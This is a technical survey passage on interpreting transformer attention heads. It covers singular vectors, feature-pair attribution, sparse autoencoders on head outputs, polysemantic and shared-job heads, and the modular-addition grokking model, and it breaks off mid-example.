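Both versions of the head's weights give the same table, so the directions belong to the head. If we rotate the residual stream's axes, the directions rotate with them. But each step mixes the two properties. A French text gives readings of 0.96 and −0.29, and a legal text gives 0.29 and 0.96. This mixing occurs because the head reads French and legal prose along perpendicular directions but writes them along directions that are not perpendicular, while the SVD requires perpendicular directions for both reading and writing.

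The first singular vector is the direction that the matrix stretches most. This is a natural mathematical choice, but the direction may not be meaningful, and real text may never produce activations along it. The SVD also gives at most as many directions as the head has dimensions, so it can't list all the features if the head handles more than that.

Equal singular values cause a different problem. A head with the OV matrix [2 0; 0 2] doubles everything, so any two perpendicular directions form a valid SVD. When the values are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can rotate the singular vectors a long way. The matrix [2.01 0; 0 2] has singular vectors along the axes, while those of [2 0.01; 0.01 2] lie at 45 degrees to them, though no entry differs by more than 0.01. When several singular values are close, only the subspace that their vectors span is well defined, and it makes little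 sense to name the vectors separately.

#### From word lists to tests

In 2022, researchers multiplied the output directions of OV matrices in GPT-2 medium by the unembedding and looked at the highest-scoring tokens for each direction. Many of the lists had a clear theme. One late head had separate directions for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. The first direction usually just gave the most common words, though, and the method never worked for QK matrices. These lists suggest what a direction could do to the output, but they don't show whether the model uses it.

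Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, decomposed the QK, OV and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into singular directions and gave each direction a mask between 0 and 1. They trained the masks to keep as few directions as possible while leaving the model's predictions on a task unchanged. In the OV and MLP matrices, they gave masked directions activations from an altered prompt instead of deleting them.

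One task was indirect object identification, in which the model completes a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to" with "Anna". The others were choosing a pronoun that fits a name and predicting a number greater than an earlier one.

| Task | Directions kept | Accuracy, masked model | Accuracy, full model | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
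| Pronouns | 3.2% | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Greater number | 4.8% | not given | not given | 0.33 |

The pronoun result is good, but the indirect-object model lost 9 points of accuracy, and the score of 0.33 on the third task is hard to reconcile with the claim that pruning had minimal impact there. Keeping the directions with the largest singular values changed the predictions substantially more than keeping the learned selection did. In one head that matters for the indirect-object task, the top direction detected the first token of the text, while the seventh separated names from verbs and other action words.

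So a few singular directions can account for much of the performance on a task, but we can't identify them from their singular values. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for equating a singular direction with a subroutine. A trained mask can also find a useful subset in many different bases, so needing only a few directions is not enough evidence to prefer the singular basis.

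#### Why alignment might happen

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) offered some justification for using singular vectors as coordinates in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*. They added an attention head to the toy model of superposition so that they could compare the head's singular vectors with known features. The model stored 20 features in 10 dimensions, and the head had to attend when one particular feature was in the query token and another was in the key token. After training, the QK matrix had only one large singular value, and the two corresponding singular vectors pointed along those two features. Training had also made those two features perpendicular to all the others.

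They also proved what the singular vectors should be when the features are fixed. On the query side, the singular vector is proportional to S⁻¹x, where x is the feature's direction and S is the sum of wwᵀ over all feature directions w. If the features spread evenly in all directions, S⁻¹x points along x. Otherwise it is a direction for reading x while avoiding interference from the other features. In the earlier example, where French adds (1, 0) and legal prose adds (1, 1), S = [2 1; 1 1] and S⁻¹x = (1, −1) for French, which is the direction a good probe for French would use. We should therefore expect QK singular vectors to resemble probes more than steering vectors.

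In an experiment with 20 feature pairs, every pair aligned with singular vectors. Each pair had a different target strength, which avoided the problem of equal singular values. In another test, the researchers froze the features in arrangements as uneven as those they had estimated for GPT-2, and the average cosine similarity stayed above 0.75.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Franco and colleagues tested indirectly whether a head's singular vectors align with them. A head's attention score is a sum with one term for each pair of singular vectors. If the vectors match features, and only a few relevant features are present, a few terms should account for most of the score. They checked this in Pythia-160M at heads already known to matter for the indirect-object task. They compared the score of the attended token with the average score of the others. The sums became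 concentrated in fewer terms during training, and one to four terms were typically enough to reach the full difference. The largest terms often came from the smallest singular values.

The count makes the decomposition look a little simpler than it is, because it is the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the total. If the terms are 5, −2 and −1, the first alone exceeds the total of 2, so the count is one even though the other two terms matter. A second measure, which uses absolute sizes, also showed the concentration. The concentration disappeared when Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular vectors while keeping the singular values, which rules out the singular values as the explanation. But this rotation produces a different QK matrix, whereas the rotation controls in the residual stream left the model's function unchanged. The result therefore doesn't show that singular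 vectors describe the original head better than other axes would.

Even so, QK singular vectors look like a reasonable source of candidate coordinates. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses them to trace which earlier components produced the signals that made a head attend to a token in a particular prompt.

### Pairs of features

A researcher who already has a dictionary of residual-stream features can describe a head by what it does to those features, without interpreting the head's own directions. In one of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah describes several familiar heads this way. A copying head's OV matrix maps a feature for X to a feature that makes the model say X, and a previous-token head's OV matrix maps it to a feature for "the previous token was X".

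In 2021, before such dictionaries existed, researchers used tokens as a substitute. They multiplied the embedding, OV and unembedding matrices and looked for positive eigenvalues, which indicate directions that the product scales without flipping. A head that raises the probability of the tokens it reads has many positive eigenvalues. This method works best in small models, where the embeddings and unembeddings are close to the features that a head reads and writes.

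The same approach can explain where a head attends. Write the residual vectors at the query and key positions as sums of features, with an error for whatever the dictionary misses:

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + e, and y = b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + … + e′.

The attention score before scaling is xᵀ W_QK y. Multiplying out the brackets gives

Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ (fᵢᵀ W_QK fⱼ) + terms that include an error.

Each term in the double sum is the product of one feature's strength at the query, one feature's strength at the key, and the head's match value for that pair. Any constant vector in the dictionary's reconstruction adds similar terms. Suppose a query token has "yellow" at strength 2 and "adjective" at strength 1, a key token has "banana" at strength 3 and "noun" at strength 1, and the head's only nonzero match values are 0.5 for yellow with banana and −1 for adjective with noun. The contributions are 3 and −1, so the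 score is 2. If "red" replaces "yellow" at the same strength and its match value with "banana" is −0.5, the score falls to −4.

The sum is exact and doesn't depend on the head's internal coordinates or the residual axes. But with 64 active latents at each position, it has 4,096 pairs, so the method is useful only if a few of them account for most of the sum.

#### How a model checks the colour of a banana

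Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models. They asked it to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answered yes, and no when they changed "yellow" to "red". They had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour named in the question, but found no clear evidence of this.

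Two groups of heads, called concordance heads and discordance heads, compared the colour with the fruit directly. Both could attend from the colour token back to "banana". In concordance heads, the pair of yellow and banana features raised the attention score, and the pair of red and banana features lowered it. In discordance heads, these effects were reversed. When a concordance head attended to "banana", its OV matrix turned the banana features into a feature for plausible properties of things. A discordance head turned them into a feature for discordant statements.

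They checked this by changing the inputs to the heads' queries on the yellow prompt, weakening one "yellow" feature and strengthening one "red" feature. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the answer changed from yes to no. Scaling the output of a single head could also change the answer. The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, which suggests their role isn't limited to fruit.

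Other prompts gave more mixed lists. When the model completed a second mention of "Aunt Mary Sue", features for "Mary" matched features for "the token after Mary", and features for the names of aunts and uncles also matched each other. A single pair of directions would have missed one of these matches.

#### What the pairs leave out

A score alone doesn't explain an attention weight, because the softmax compares it with the scores at all other positions. A head may attend to one token mainly because something lowered the scores of the rest. Kamath and colleagues can compute those scores too, but they still have to search them by hand for the important ones.

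The pairs also depend on the dictionary. A sparse autoencoder trained with a different seed could split the same score into a different list of pairs, and part of the score may be in the error terms. In a multiple-choice example, errors kept the researchers from tracing how the model recognised the correct answer.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the weights to compute how well each pair of dictionary features matches, without running a prompt. The results show what a head could respond to, but a real token has many features at once, and some pairs may hardly ever occur. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for matching query and key features in covariances, without a dictionary or training.

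### Autoencoders on head outputs

Another option is to train a dictionary on what the heads produce. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, took each head's weighted average of values before the output matrix is applied, and joined the averages from all the heads in a layer into one vector. In GPT-2 small, this vector has 12 × 64 = 768 entries. They trained one autoencoder on the whole vector instead of one per head because a feature may be spread over several heads.

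Each direction in the resulting dictionary has 12 slices, one for each head. Dividing the length of each slice by the sum of all 12 lengths gives that head's share of the feature. If two slices have lengths 0.8 and 0.6 and the rest are zero, the two heads get 57 and 43 percent of the feature. A feature's activation can also be split among earlier tokens, since each head's average is a weighted sum of the values at those tokens.

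The method worked reasonably well on GPT-2 small. Between 3 and 21 latents were active on an average token, depending on the layer. Replacing a layer's head outputs with their reconstructions preserved 76 to 99 percent of the benefit the model gets from those outputs, measured against setting them to zero. The researchers sampled 30 latents per layer and judged about 80 percent of them interpretable. In a layer of Gemma 2B, the share was 66 percent. In a separate two-layer model, one latent represented "the next word is 'board', because it followed this word earlier", and its strong activations nearly always fitted that description.

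The slice lengths depend partly on the arbitrary scale of each head's value coordinates. Multiplying a head's value weights by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 leaves the model's output unchanged, but makes that head's part of the long vector ten times as large. An autoencoder trained on the new vector would have larger slices for that head, and its training would put more weight on reconstructing that part. Ordinary transformer training probably keeps such imbalances small. Still, it would be safer to multiply each slice by its head's output matrix before measuring its length, since the result is a vector in the residual stream, where lengths can be compared.

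#### Attention outputs fill fewer dimensions

Some researchers train the autoencoder on the layer's final output, after the output matrix, which avoids the arbitrary scaling. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, a paper first released in August 2025, found that this output uses surprisingly few dimensions. They collected 10 million activation vectors, took the singular values of the whole collection and computed

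effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ),

where pₖ is the share of the kth singular value in their total. Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while values of 3 and 1 give about 1.75.

The effective rank of attention outputs was around 60 percent of the number of dimensions, compared with around 90 percent for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, keeping 99 percent of the output's benefit required 39 percent of the dimensions for attention and 95 percent for the MLP. The output matrix causes much of the low effective rank in attention outputs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the heads write into overlapping subspaces, so together they span fewer dimensions than the sum of their individual dimensions.

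A latent that starts in a random direction points partly into dimensions that the activations barely use, and it may never become active. Wang and colleagues call a latent dead if it stays inactive for 10 million tokens. Across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, autoencoders had more dead latents when the activations had a lower effective rank. The researchers therefore projected the starting directions onto the subspace in which the activations vary most, and trained with SparseAdam, a version of Adam that updates only the parameters with nonzero gradients. With both changes, the share of dead latents in a dictionary of a million fell from 87 percent to below 1 percent.

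At that size, many latents stayed dead with the new starting directions alone, so the optimizer matters as well. An older method for reviving dead latents left fewer of them at the largest sizes than the new starting directions did, but reconstructed the activations less well. Wang and colleagues say that the causal link between low rank and dead latents is unresolved, although elsewhere they call low rank a root cause. Either way, it is sound to measure the effective rank of attention outputs before training a dictionary on them, and to start the latents in the subspace the activations occupy, though latents that stay alive still need the usual checks.

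### Giving a head a preferred direction

All these methods take a finished model and look for good coordinates in it. Silverstein and colleagues instead changed the architecture so that each head would have a preferred direction from the start. They added a bias to every query and every value. These biases are drawn at random for each batch of text rather than learned, and the finished model uses their averages. Each of the 64 entries of the query bias averages 0.5, so the preferred direction is (0.5, 0.5, …, 0.5).

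The biases vary randomly from batch to batch because a single fixed direction would still allow every rotation around it. The variation removes that freedom during training. A key bias would have no effect, because the softmax cancels it.

The query bias adds the same amount to a key's score whatever the query is. A head with 64 coordinates divides scores by √64 = 8, and its query bias has an average length of 4. A key of length 4 whose cosine similarity with the bias is 0.9 gets an extra 4 × 4 × 0.9 / 8 = 1.8, which multiplies its weight before normalisation by about 6. Pointing the same key the opposite way lowers its score by 1.8 instead. The model can learn to favour or ignore whole classes of tokens by turning their keys toward or away from the bias.

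#### Effects on training

Silverstein and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 small on 500 million tokens. They expected the biases to help optimizers whose steps don't depend on the choice of axes, especially Energy Conserving Descent (ECD), a physics-based method that can waste movement on rotations that don't change the model's output. The table gives the best validation loss from two seeds.

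| Optimizer | Without biases | With both biases |
|---|---|---|
| ECD | 3.93 | 3.35 |
| SGD with momentum | 3.84 | 3.67 |
| SOAP | 3.49 | 3.33 |
| AdamW | 3.38 | 3.53 |

AdamW was the only optimizer to get worse. It already treats the native axes differently from other directions, so it had less to gain. With only the query bias, its loss was 3.35, compared with 3.38, which suggests that the value bias caused the decline, though this run used a single seed.

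The large gain for ECD also depended on an unusual MLP nonlinearity. With GELU, which GPT-2 normally uses, the model without biases already reached a loss of 3.17, and adding biases lowered it by only 0.03. On a small set of logic puzzles, the average improvement across 12 ECD models was not statistically significant. The method is therefore unproven as a way to train better models.

#### Which tokens the heads favour

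To see how the heads used the new direction, Silverstein and colleagues multiplied every token's embedding by each head's key weights and compared the result with the average query bias. In ECD models with both biases, the best-aligned tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.73, compared with 0.49 in models without them. One first-layer head favoured "Considering", "Given", "Overall" and "Assuming", all with similarities above 0.92, and suppressed word fragments such as "oll" and "rim".

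In all 12 ECD models, words that start sentences were 3 to 22 times as common among the most favoured tokens as among the most suppressed ones. Question words were also more common among the most favoured tokens in 11 of the 12 models, and encoding errors and similar noise were less common in 11. The analysis is most convincing for the first layer, because heads in later layers read residual vectors that earlier layers have changed rather than bare embeddings.

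The method gives one direction in each head a clear role, but it doesn't make an individual entry such as entry 17 meaningful. Once training ends, only the average biases remain, and rotating a head's queries and keys around the preferred direction again leaves the output unchanged.

We can also find a comparable direction without retraining. In any model with query biases, multiplying a head's query bias by the transpose of its key weights gives a direction in the residual stream that doesn't depend on the head's coordinates. The more a token's residual vector points along this direction, the higher its attention score, regardless of the query. Kamath and colleagues saw such an effect in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a constant term on the query side made some heads attend to names in general.

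### Matching the coordinates to the question

Singular vectors take very little computation, so they are a sensible place to start with an unfamiliar head. Feature pairs require a trained dictionary, but they give a testable explanation of why the head attended to a particular token. When both are available, researchers can check one against the other. Kamath and colleagues found the concordance and discordance heads through features, then looked at the eigenvalues of the heads' QK matrices, which can be computed without a dictionary. The eigenvalues were mostly positive for the concordance heads and mostly negative for the discordance heads, as expected from the feature analysis.

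| Question | What to use | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Could this head depend on position, or copy what it reads? | Numbers computed from the whole QK or OV matrix | They describe capacity, not behaviour on a given text |
| What directions might this head read and write? | Singular vectors | Close singular values make them unstable, and large ones need not matter |
| Why did this head attend to this token? | Pairs of query and key features | The list depends on the dictionary and leaves out competing tokens |
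| What information does attention add in this layer? | An autoencoder on the outputs of all heads | Slice lengths depend on arbitrary scales, and many latents may be dead |
| Which tokens does this head favour whatever the query? | The query bias combined with the key weights | Many current models have no query bias |

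## Judging whether an attention head does one job or several

Attention heads are natural units to name because the architecture fixes them, and researchers have named many, such as induction heads and previous-token heads, after a job they do. But training can give a head several jobs, or use several heads for the same job. Kissane and colleagues estimated in 2024 that at least 90 percent of the heads in GPT-2 small have several unrelated roles.

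Misjudging how jobs are divided among heads can spoil an experiment. Researchers often switch a head off to see what the model can no longer do. If the head has several jobs, they all fail together. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that the test then shows that the head is important but not what it is for. If several heads share a job, switching one off may change little, even though it normally contributes.

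### Studying a head on ordinary text

Researchers named many attention heads for their behaviour on a single narrow task. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a visualisation tool to study heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku on a broad range of text instead.

Researchers start with the passages where a head attends most strongly and look at which tokens attend to which. Next they take the token pairs for which the head's output is largest, collect the query, key and output vectors, and plot these vectors along the few directions in which they vary most (principal component analysis, or PCA). Separate clusters suggest separate jobs. They then use feature-pair attribution to form a guess about why the head attended to a particular token, and test that guess on sentences written for the purpose.

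In one successful case, a head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" in a poem. An ordinary induction head would have attended there only if the earlier word had also been "gleam". The attribution paired a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copied the line break, so it does the same job as an ordinary induction head but matches sounds instead of tokens.

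Luger and colleagues treat PCA only as a source of hypotheses. Vectors can form clusters along directions that hardly affect attention, and two jobs may differ only along directions the plot leaves out. Stretching a head's internal coordinates can change the directions along which the vectors vary most, so a plot without separate clusters is weak evidence that a head has only one job.

### A head with three jobs

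Earlier work had identified an early-layer head that helps the model keep track of line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that the head also does two other things on ordinary text. It attends from the second token to the first in years from 1000 to 1999, which the tokenizer splits into two tokens, such as "1" and "776". It also attends between the pieces of long words, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

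The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the queries, the keys and the outputs, and they accounted for most of the examples. This is good evidence that the head is polysemantic. Luger and colleagues have not done the more direct test of constructing three heads, each with one of the behaviours, and checking whether together they reproduce the original head's output.

For years, the attributions paired a feature for the token "1" with features for the three digits that follow, which suggested that the head would handle every year up to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. The attention patterns and attributions hadn't revealed this limit, and they don't explain it. A sweep like this is worth running whenever a proposed job covers a range of inputs, because the examples that suggested the job may all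 come from the part of the range where the head responds.

Unlike an MLP neuron, a head can have several jobs without any superposition. A neuron writes along a single direction, so if it has two meanings, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. A head with 64 value coordinates can write in 64 dimensions, so it can put information about years along one direction and line width along another. Later layers can then separate them without help from other heads. Luger and colleagues don't know whether the line-width head works this way or also shares its jobs with other heads.

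### A head that may have one general job

Kamath and colleagues found a head that helps Claude 3.5 Haiku answer multiple-choice questions by attending to the correct option. On ordinary text, none of the examples that activated it most strongly was a multiple-choice question. PCA also showed no sign of separate jobs, because the head's queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud.

The attributions suggested a common pattern. A key-side feature marked some content as relevant, a query-side feature indicated that the model was about to produce content of that kind, and the head then copied the marked content. The pattern appeared with multiple-choice answers, labels in a sentiment task and the speakers in a dialogue. But each case involved different features, so the head could have one general job or many jobs with a similar structure.

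To decide between these, Luger and colleagues multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key weights and checked which other features ended up closest to it. Most of those features also marked some kind of relevant content, although they were nearly perpendicular to one another in the residual stream. When they ran the same test on the line-width head with a feature for years, the closest features were all about years. The answer-selection head therefore seems to treat different kinds of relevant content alike, as a head with one general job would.

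Angles between keys are arbitrary, so a safer test would compare how strongly two features match the same set of query features. The strength of these matches depends only on the QK matrix.

Luger and colleagues think the head probably has one job, but they are not fully convinced because they have examined only a few examples and their description of the job is too vague to test on the rest. Almost any word that a model copies is relevant in some sense, so it is hard to imagine a counterexample. The line-width head was easier to judge because each of its jobs has a definite rule that an example can break.

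### A head with a partial explanation

A third head, in the middle layers, mostly attends between place names, along with some names of people and sports teams. Two examples count against the first impression that it connects things that belong together. It attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for. In a test sentence, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid.

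Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences that each named five cities and said they were all in one country, although one was foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. A head with no preference would do this about 20 percent of the time.

The head's weights show how this happens. Luger and colleagues computed its queries for countries and its keys for cities, and subtracted the average from each. A country's query had an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had an average similarity of 0.17. So the head lowers the scores of cities that belong to the country, and the softmax leaves more attention for the city that doesn't. The head's internal coordinates affect the size of the −0.47 but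 not the sign of each match between a query and a key.

The explanation works less well on ordinary text. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head put 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", on the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had copied Zambian features to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell to 0.08, as the explanation predicts. But with 51 other African countries, the median attention was only 0.27, so something else must have contributed to the 0.87.

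Many other examples didn't clearly fit. Some weren't about places, and others had only places from the same region. Luger and colleagues think they have found part of what the head does with places. The 98 percent result establishes a mechanism but not everything the head does, because the test sentences covered only the case that the mechanism was meant to explain.

### How several heads can share a job

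Suppose one head puts 60 percent of its attention on the previous token and 40 percent on the start of the line, while another puts 20 percent on the previous token and 80 percent on the start of the line. If the first head writes some piece of information at strength 2 and the second writes it at strength −1, the previous token contributes 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.2 = 1 and the start of the line contributes 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.8 = 0. Together, the heads move that information only from the previous token. With strengths of −0.5 and 1.5, they can move other information only from the start of the line.

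Someone who studied either head alone would see a mixture of two jobs. This is attention superposition, in which several heads share one behaviour and also contribute to others. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more strictly, for layers that spread more behaviours over a group of heads than the group has heads. The example doesn't meet this definition, because it has two behaviours and two heads. A toy model from 2024 did, with five behaviours in two heads.

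### Letting each feature mix the heads

*Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) looked for shared jobs in a real 18-layer language model. It trained multi-token transcoders, which replace an attention layer with a large set of sparse features. An encoder reads the residual vector at each token and determines which features are active there. Each feature also has one strength per head, like the 2 and −1 in the example. The feature's attention pattern is the sum of the layer's attention patterns, weighted by these strengths, and it moves the feature's activation to later positions. A decoder then writes the feature's direction into the output at those positions.

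Many of the 100,000 features had clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as a 2 in a long list of 1s. Induction features mostly used heads already known to be induction heads, and several of these features often mixed the heads in nearly the same proportions.

To test whether the mixing mattered, Jermyn and colleagues trained other versions in which each feature could use only one head. These versions usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and their features attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated. They considered these results moderate evidence for attention superposition.

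Part of the factor of two to four could simply come from heads duplicating each other's jobs, rather than from jobs that only emerge from several heads together. If two induction heads each copy the same names, a feature that mixes heads can describe both at once, while the restricted version needs a separate feature for each, even though each head makes sense on its own.

#### Jobs that span layers

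Jermyn and colleagues also trained one sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together and compared it with two separate autoencoders for the same layers. The joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features to reach the same error. They took this as significant evidence that attention representations span layers.

It is weaker evidence that the layers share a job. Values are computed linearly from the residual stream, so a feature that stays in the stream from layer 4 to layer 10 can appear in the values of both. Two separate autoencoders represent such a feature twice, while a joint one represents it once. We would therefore expect the joint autoencoder to need up to 50% fewer features whenever the two layers read the same information, even if they use it for different purposes.

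By May 2026, the position at Anthropic was more cautious. *HeadVis*, which Jermyn also co-authored, says that some behaviours are probably spread over several heads but that no example has been confirmed in a real language model. Luger and colleagues would accept as an example a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but becomes clear when several heads are viewed together. The heads that control line breaks don't qualify, because each is interpretable by itself.

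### Replacing a layer with thousands of small heads

Multi-token transcoders use the model's own attention patterns, so they can't explain why the model attends where it does. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), which replaces each attention layer with thousands of small heads trained to learn new patterns. Each head reads one direction in the residual stream and writes one direction, and only the most active heads contribute at each token.

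In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 small heads replaced the 12 original heads in each layer, with 64 active per token. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 small heads replaced the 32 originals in each layer, with 128 active per token. The queries and keys kept their original size because smaller ones made the replacement much worse. To save parameters, groups of 64 or 128 small heads shared the same query and key weights.

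Many of the small heads had narrow jobs. In Pythia, one performed induction only for "you", and its output came about equally from two original induction heads. In Llama, several small heads worked together on sums such as 36 + 62. One responded when the first number was between 27 and 43, another when its last digit was 4, 5 or 6, and a third when its last digit was 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. A language model's descriptions of the small heads in Pythia were about as accurate as its descriptions of autoencoder features. They were significantly better in 6 of 24 comparisons, worse in 3 and about the same in 15.

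He and colleagues then traced each small head in Pythia to the original heads and counted how many it took to account for 90 percent of its output. About half of the small heads came mainly from one original head, a quarter from two, an eighth from three and an eighth from more than three. The paper's main text says that about 25 percent are spread over several heads, but in this breakdown about 50 percent are.

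### Does the spreading come from the replacement?

Both methods favor a replacement that matches the layer's output with few active parts, but the parts that do this best may not be the ones the model uses.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated the problem in a case where the right answer is known. He trained transcoders on a network that computes the absolute value of each input entry separately. With varied data, the transcoders recovered the network's real parts. When he made 5 percent of the inputs identical, with ones in the first three entries and zeros elsewhere, the transcoders learned a feature for that input. This feature makes the replacement sparser because it handles the whole input alone, where the network uses three features, but it doesn't correspond to any part of the network.

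Comparisons across layers carry a similar risk. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model in which a replacement covering several layers turned a multi-step computation into a sum of single steps. The replacement matched the model's behaviour but left out the intermediate steps.

*fmxcoders* (2026) examined crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on several layers at once. It reported that a typical feature's weights were spread evenly over the layers, but only one or two layers determined when the feature was active. Although these dictionaries did not describe attention heads, the finding is a reason not to infer a shared job from spread-out weights alone.

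Two of the Lorsa results also fit this alternative reading. In one experiment, the replacements left 11.3 percent of the output's variance unexplained when they learned their own query and key weights, and 12.4 percent when they had to keep the original ones. He et al. conclude that the new weights capture information that the original weights lack. But the original attention patterns, combined with the original values, give the layer's output exactly. New patterns can help only because the replacement has other restrictions, such as one output direction per small head and a limit on how many heads can be active, so the improvement is not evidence about how the model attends.

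The small heads may also divide jobs too finely. In Pythia, there were separate small heads for induction on last names, on abbreviations, and after "and" or "with". Luger and colleagues point out that copying and counting forward may each be a single job that needs many output directions, and that methods with one direction per feature have to split such jobs. The same applies to multi-token transcoders. If the answer-selection head has one general job, either method would probably describe that job as many.

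These objections don't show that the model's heads work alone. A replacement can also reveal parts that exist in the original model, and the poor performance of the single-head version still needs an explanation. But deciding between the two readings requires an experiment on the original weights.

### Taking apart the model's own weights

Bushnaq and colleagues did such an experiment on a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They split each weight matrix into a sum of simple parts, each reading one direction and writing one direction. Training favours splits in which only a few parts matter on any given input, and it requires that the rest can be removed in any combination, including combinations chosen to do the most damage. The query matrix covers all the heads in a layer, so one part of it can affect several heads.

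In the second layer, one head puts around 60 percent of its attention on the previous token, and several others also favour recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query part and one key part, both of which matter on nearly every token. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attended to them strongly. Removing any other query part had no visible effect on this behaviour.

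This is better evidence than a good reconstruction, because the parts add up to the model's real weights and the test changes the attention of the real heads. The same query part also works with a different key part to direct attention to punctuation and line breaks, again in several heads. The main previous-token head takes part in both behaviours, so its name describes only some of what it does. Other heads also help direct attention to the previous token.

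The result still doesn't establish attention superposition. Several heads could each attend more to recent tokens independently, and a method that favours few parts could combine these separate behaviours into one because they are active together on nearly every token. The heads also seem to move somewhat different information from the recent tokens, although the evidence for this is weak. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the behaviour as distributed but don't claim it is in superposition.

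Other behaviours are more local. A query part that detects verbs in phrases such as "it is" and "there are" acts mainly in one head and less strongly in a second. Nearly all the query and key parts have some weight in every head, but Bushnaq and colleagues consider this only weak evidence that the heads share work unless an experiment supports it.

How widely a model spreads its jobs may also depend on its architecture. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared Pythia models, which have separate keys and values for each head, with Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. At comparable sizes, the circuits for induction, indirect object identification and recalling facts were far more concentrated in the Qwen models. The two families differ in other ways, including their training data, so grouped-query attention may not be the only cause. As with small circuits of neurons,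 concentration doesn't imply specialisation, because the same few heads may have other jobs.

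## Checking whether a messy learned solution breaks into understandable parts

Learned weights usually look like noise when read one number at a time. They may contain an orderly computation in unhelpful coordinates, like the French and legal texts after the 45-degree rotation. Or the model may have learned a huge number of unrelated facts that no change of coordinates would simplify. We can't tell which by looking at the weights, so we have to propose parts and then check whether the model uses them in its computation.

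### Addition modulo 113

The clearest case is a small transformer that solves one arithmetic problem. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The model had one layer with 128 residual coordinates, four heads and 512 ReLU neurons, and no normalisation. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it soon answered those perfectly while failing on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

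The embedding gives each number from 0 to 112 a vector with 128 entries. The values of one entry, listed for every number in order, jump up and down without an obvious pattern. A Fourier transform rewrites such a list as a sum of waves. A wave with frequency k completes k cycles as the number goes from 0 to 113. Waves with frequencies 1 to 56, plus a constant, can represent any list of 113 values.

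Nanda and colleagues transformed all 128 lists and combined the results into one size per frequency. Only six frequencies had a non-negligible size, and the rest of the model made significant use of only five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. In a random matrix of the same shape, each frequency would have about 1.8 percent of the total squared size, and the largest about 2.1 percent.

The Fourier transform changes the axes over the 113 numbers but not the axes of the residual stream, so the residual stream's arbitrary coordinates can't produce this result. Multiplying every embedding by the same invertible matrix could change the sizes of the six frequencies, but a frequency absent from every coordinate would stay absent.

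#### The algorithm

Each frequency k turns a number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the embedding supplies the cosine and sine of that angle. This places the numbers on a circle. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles, which requires products of the cosines and sines:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

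Nanda and colleagues attributed these products to the attention and MLP steps. The output weights then give each candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder. The model adds up these scores over its frequencies.

Take 3 + 4 modulo 5, where the answer is 2. With k = 1, each step around the circle is 72 degrees, so 3 has the cosine and sine (−0.81, −0.59) and 4 has (0.31, −0.95). The formulas give (−0.81, 0.59) for the sum, which is the point at 144 degrees, where the number 2 lies. The scores are:

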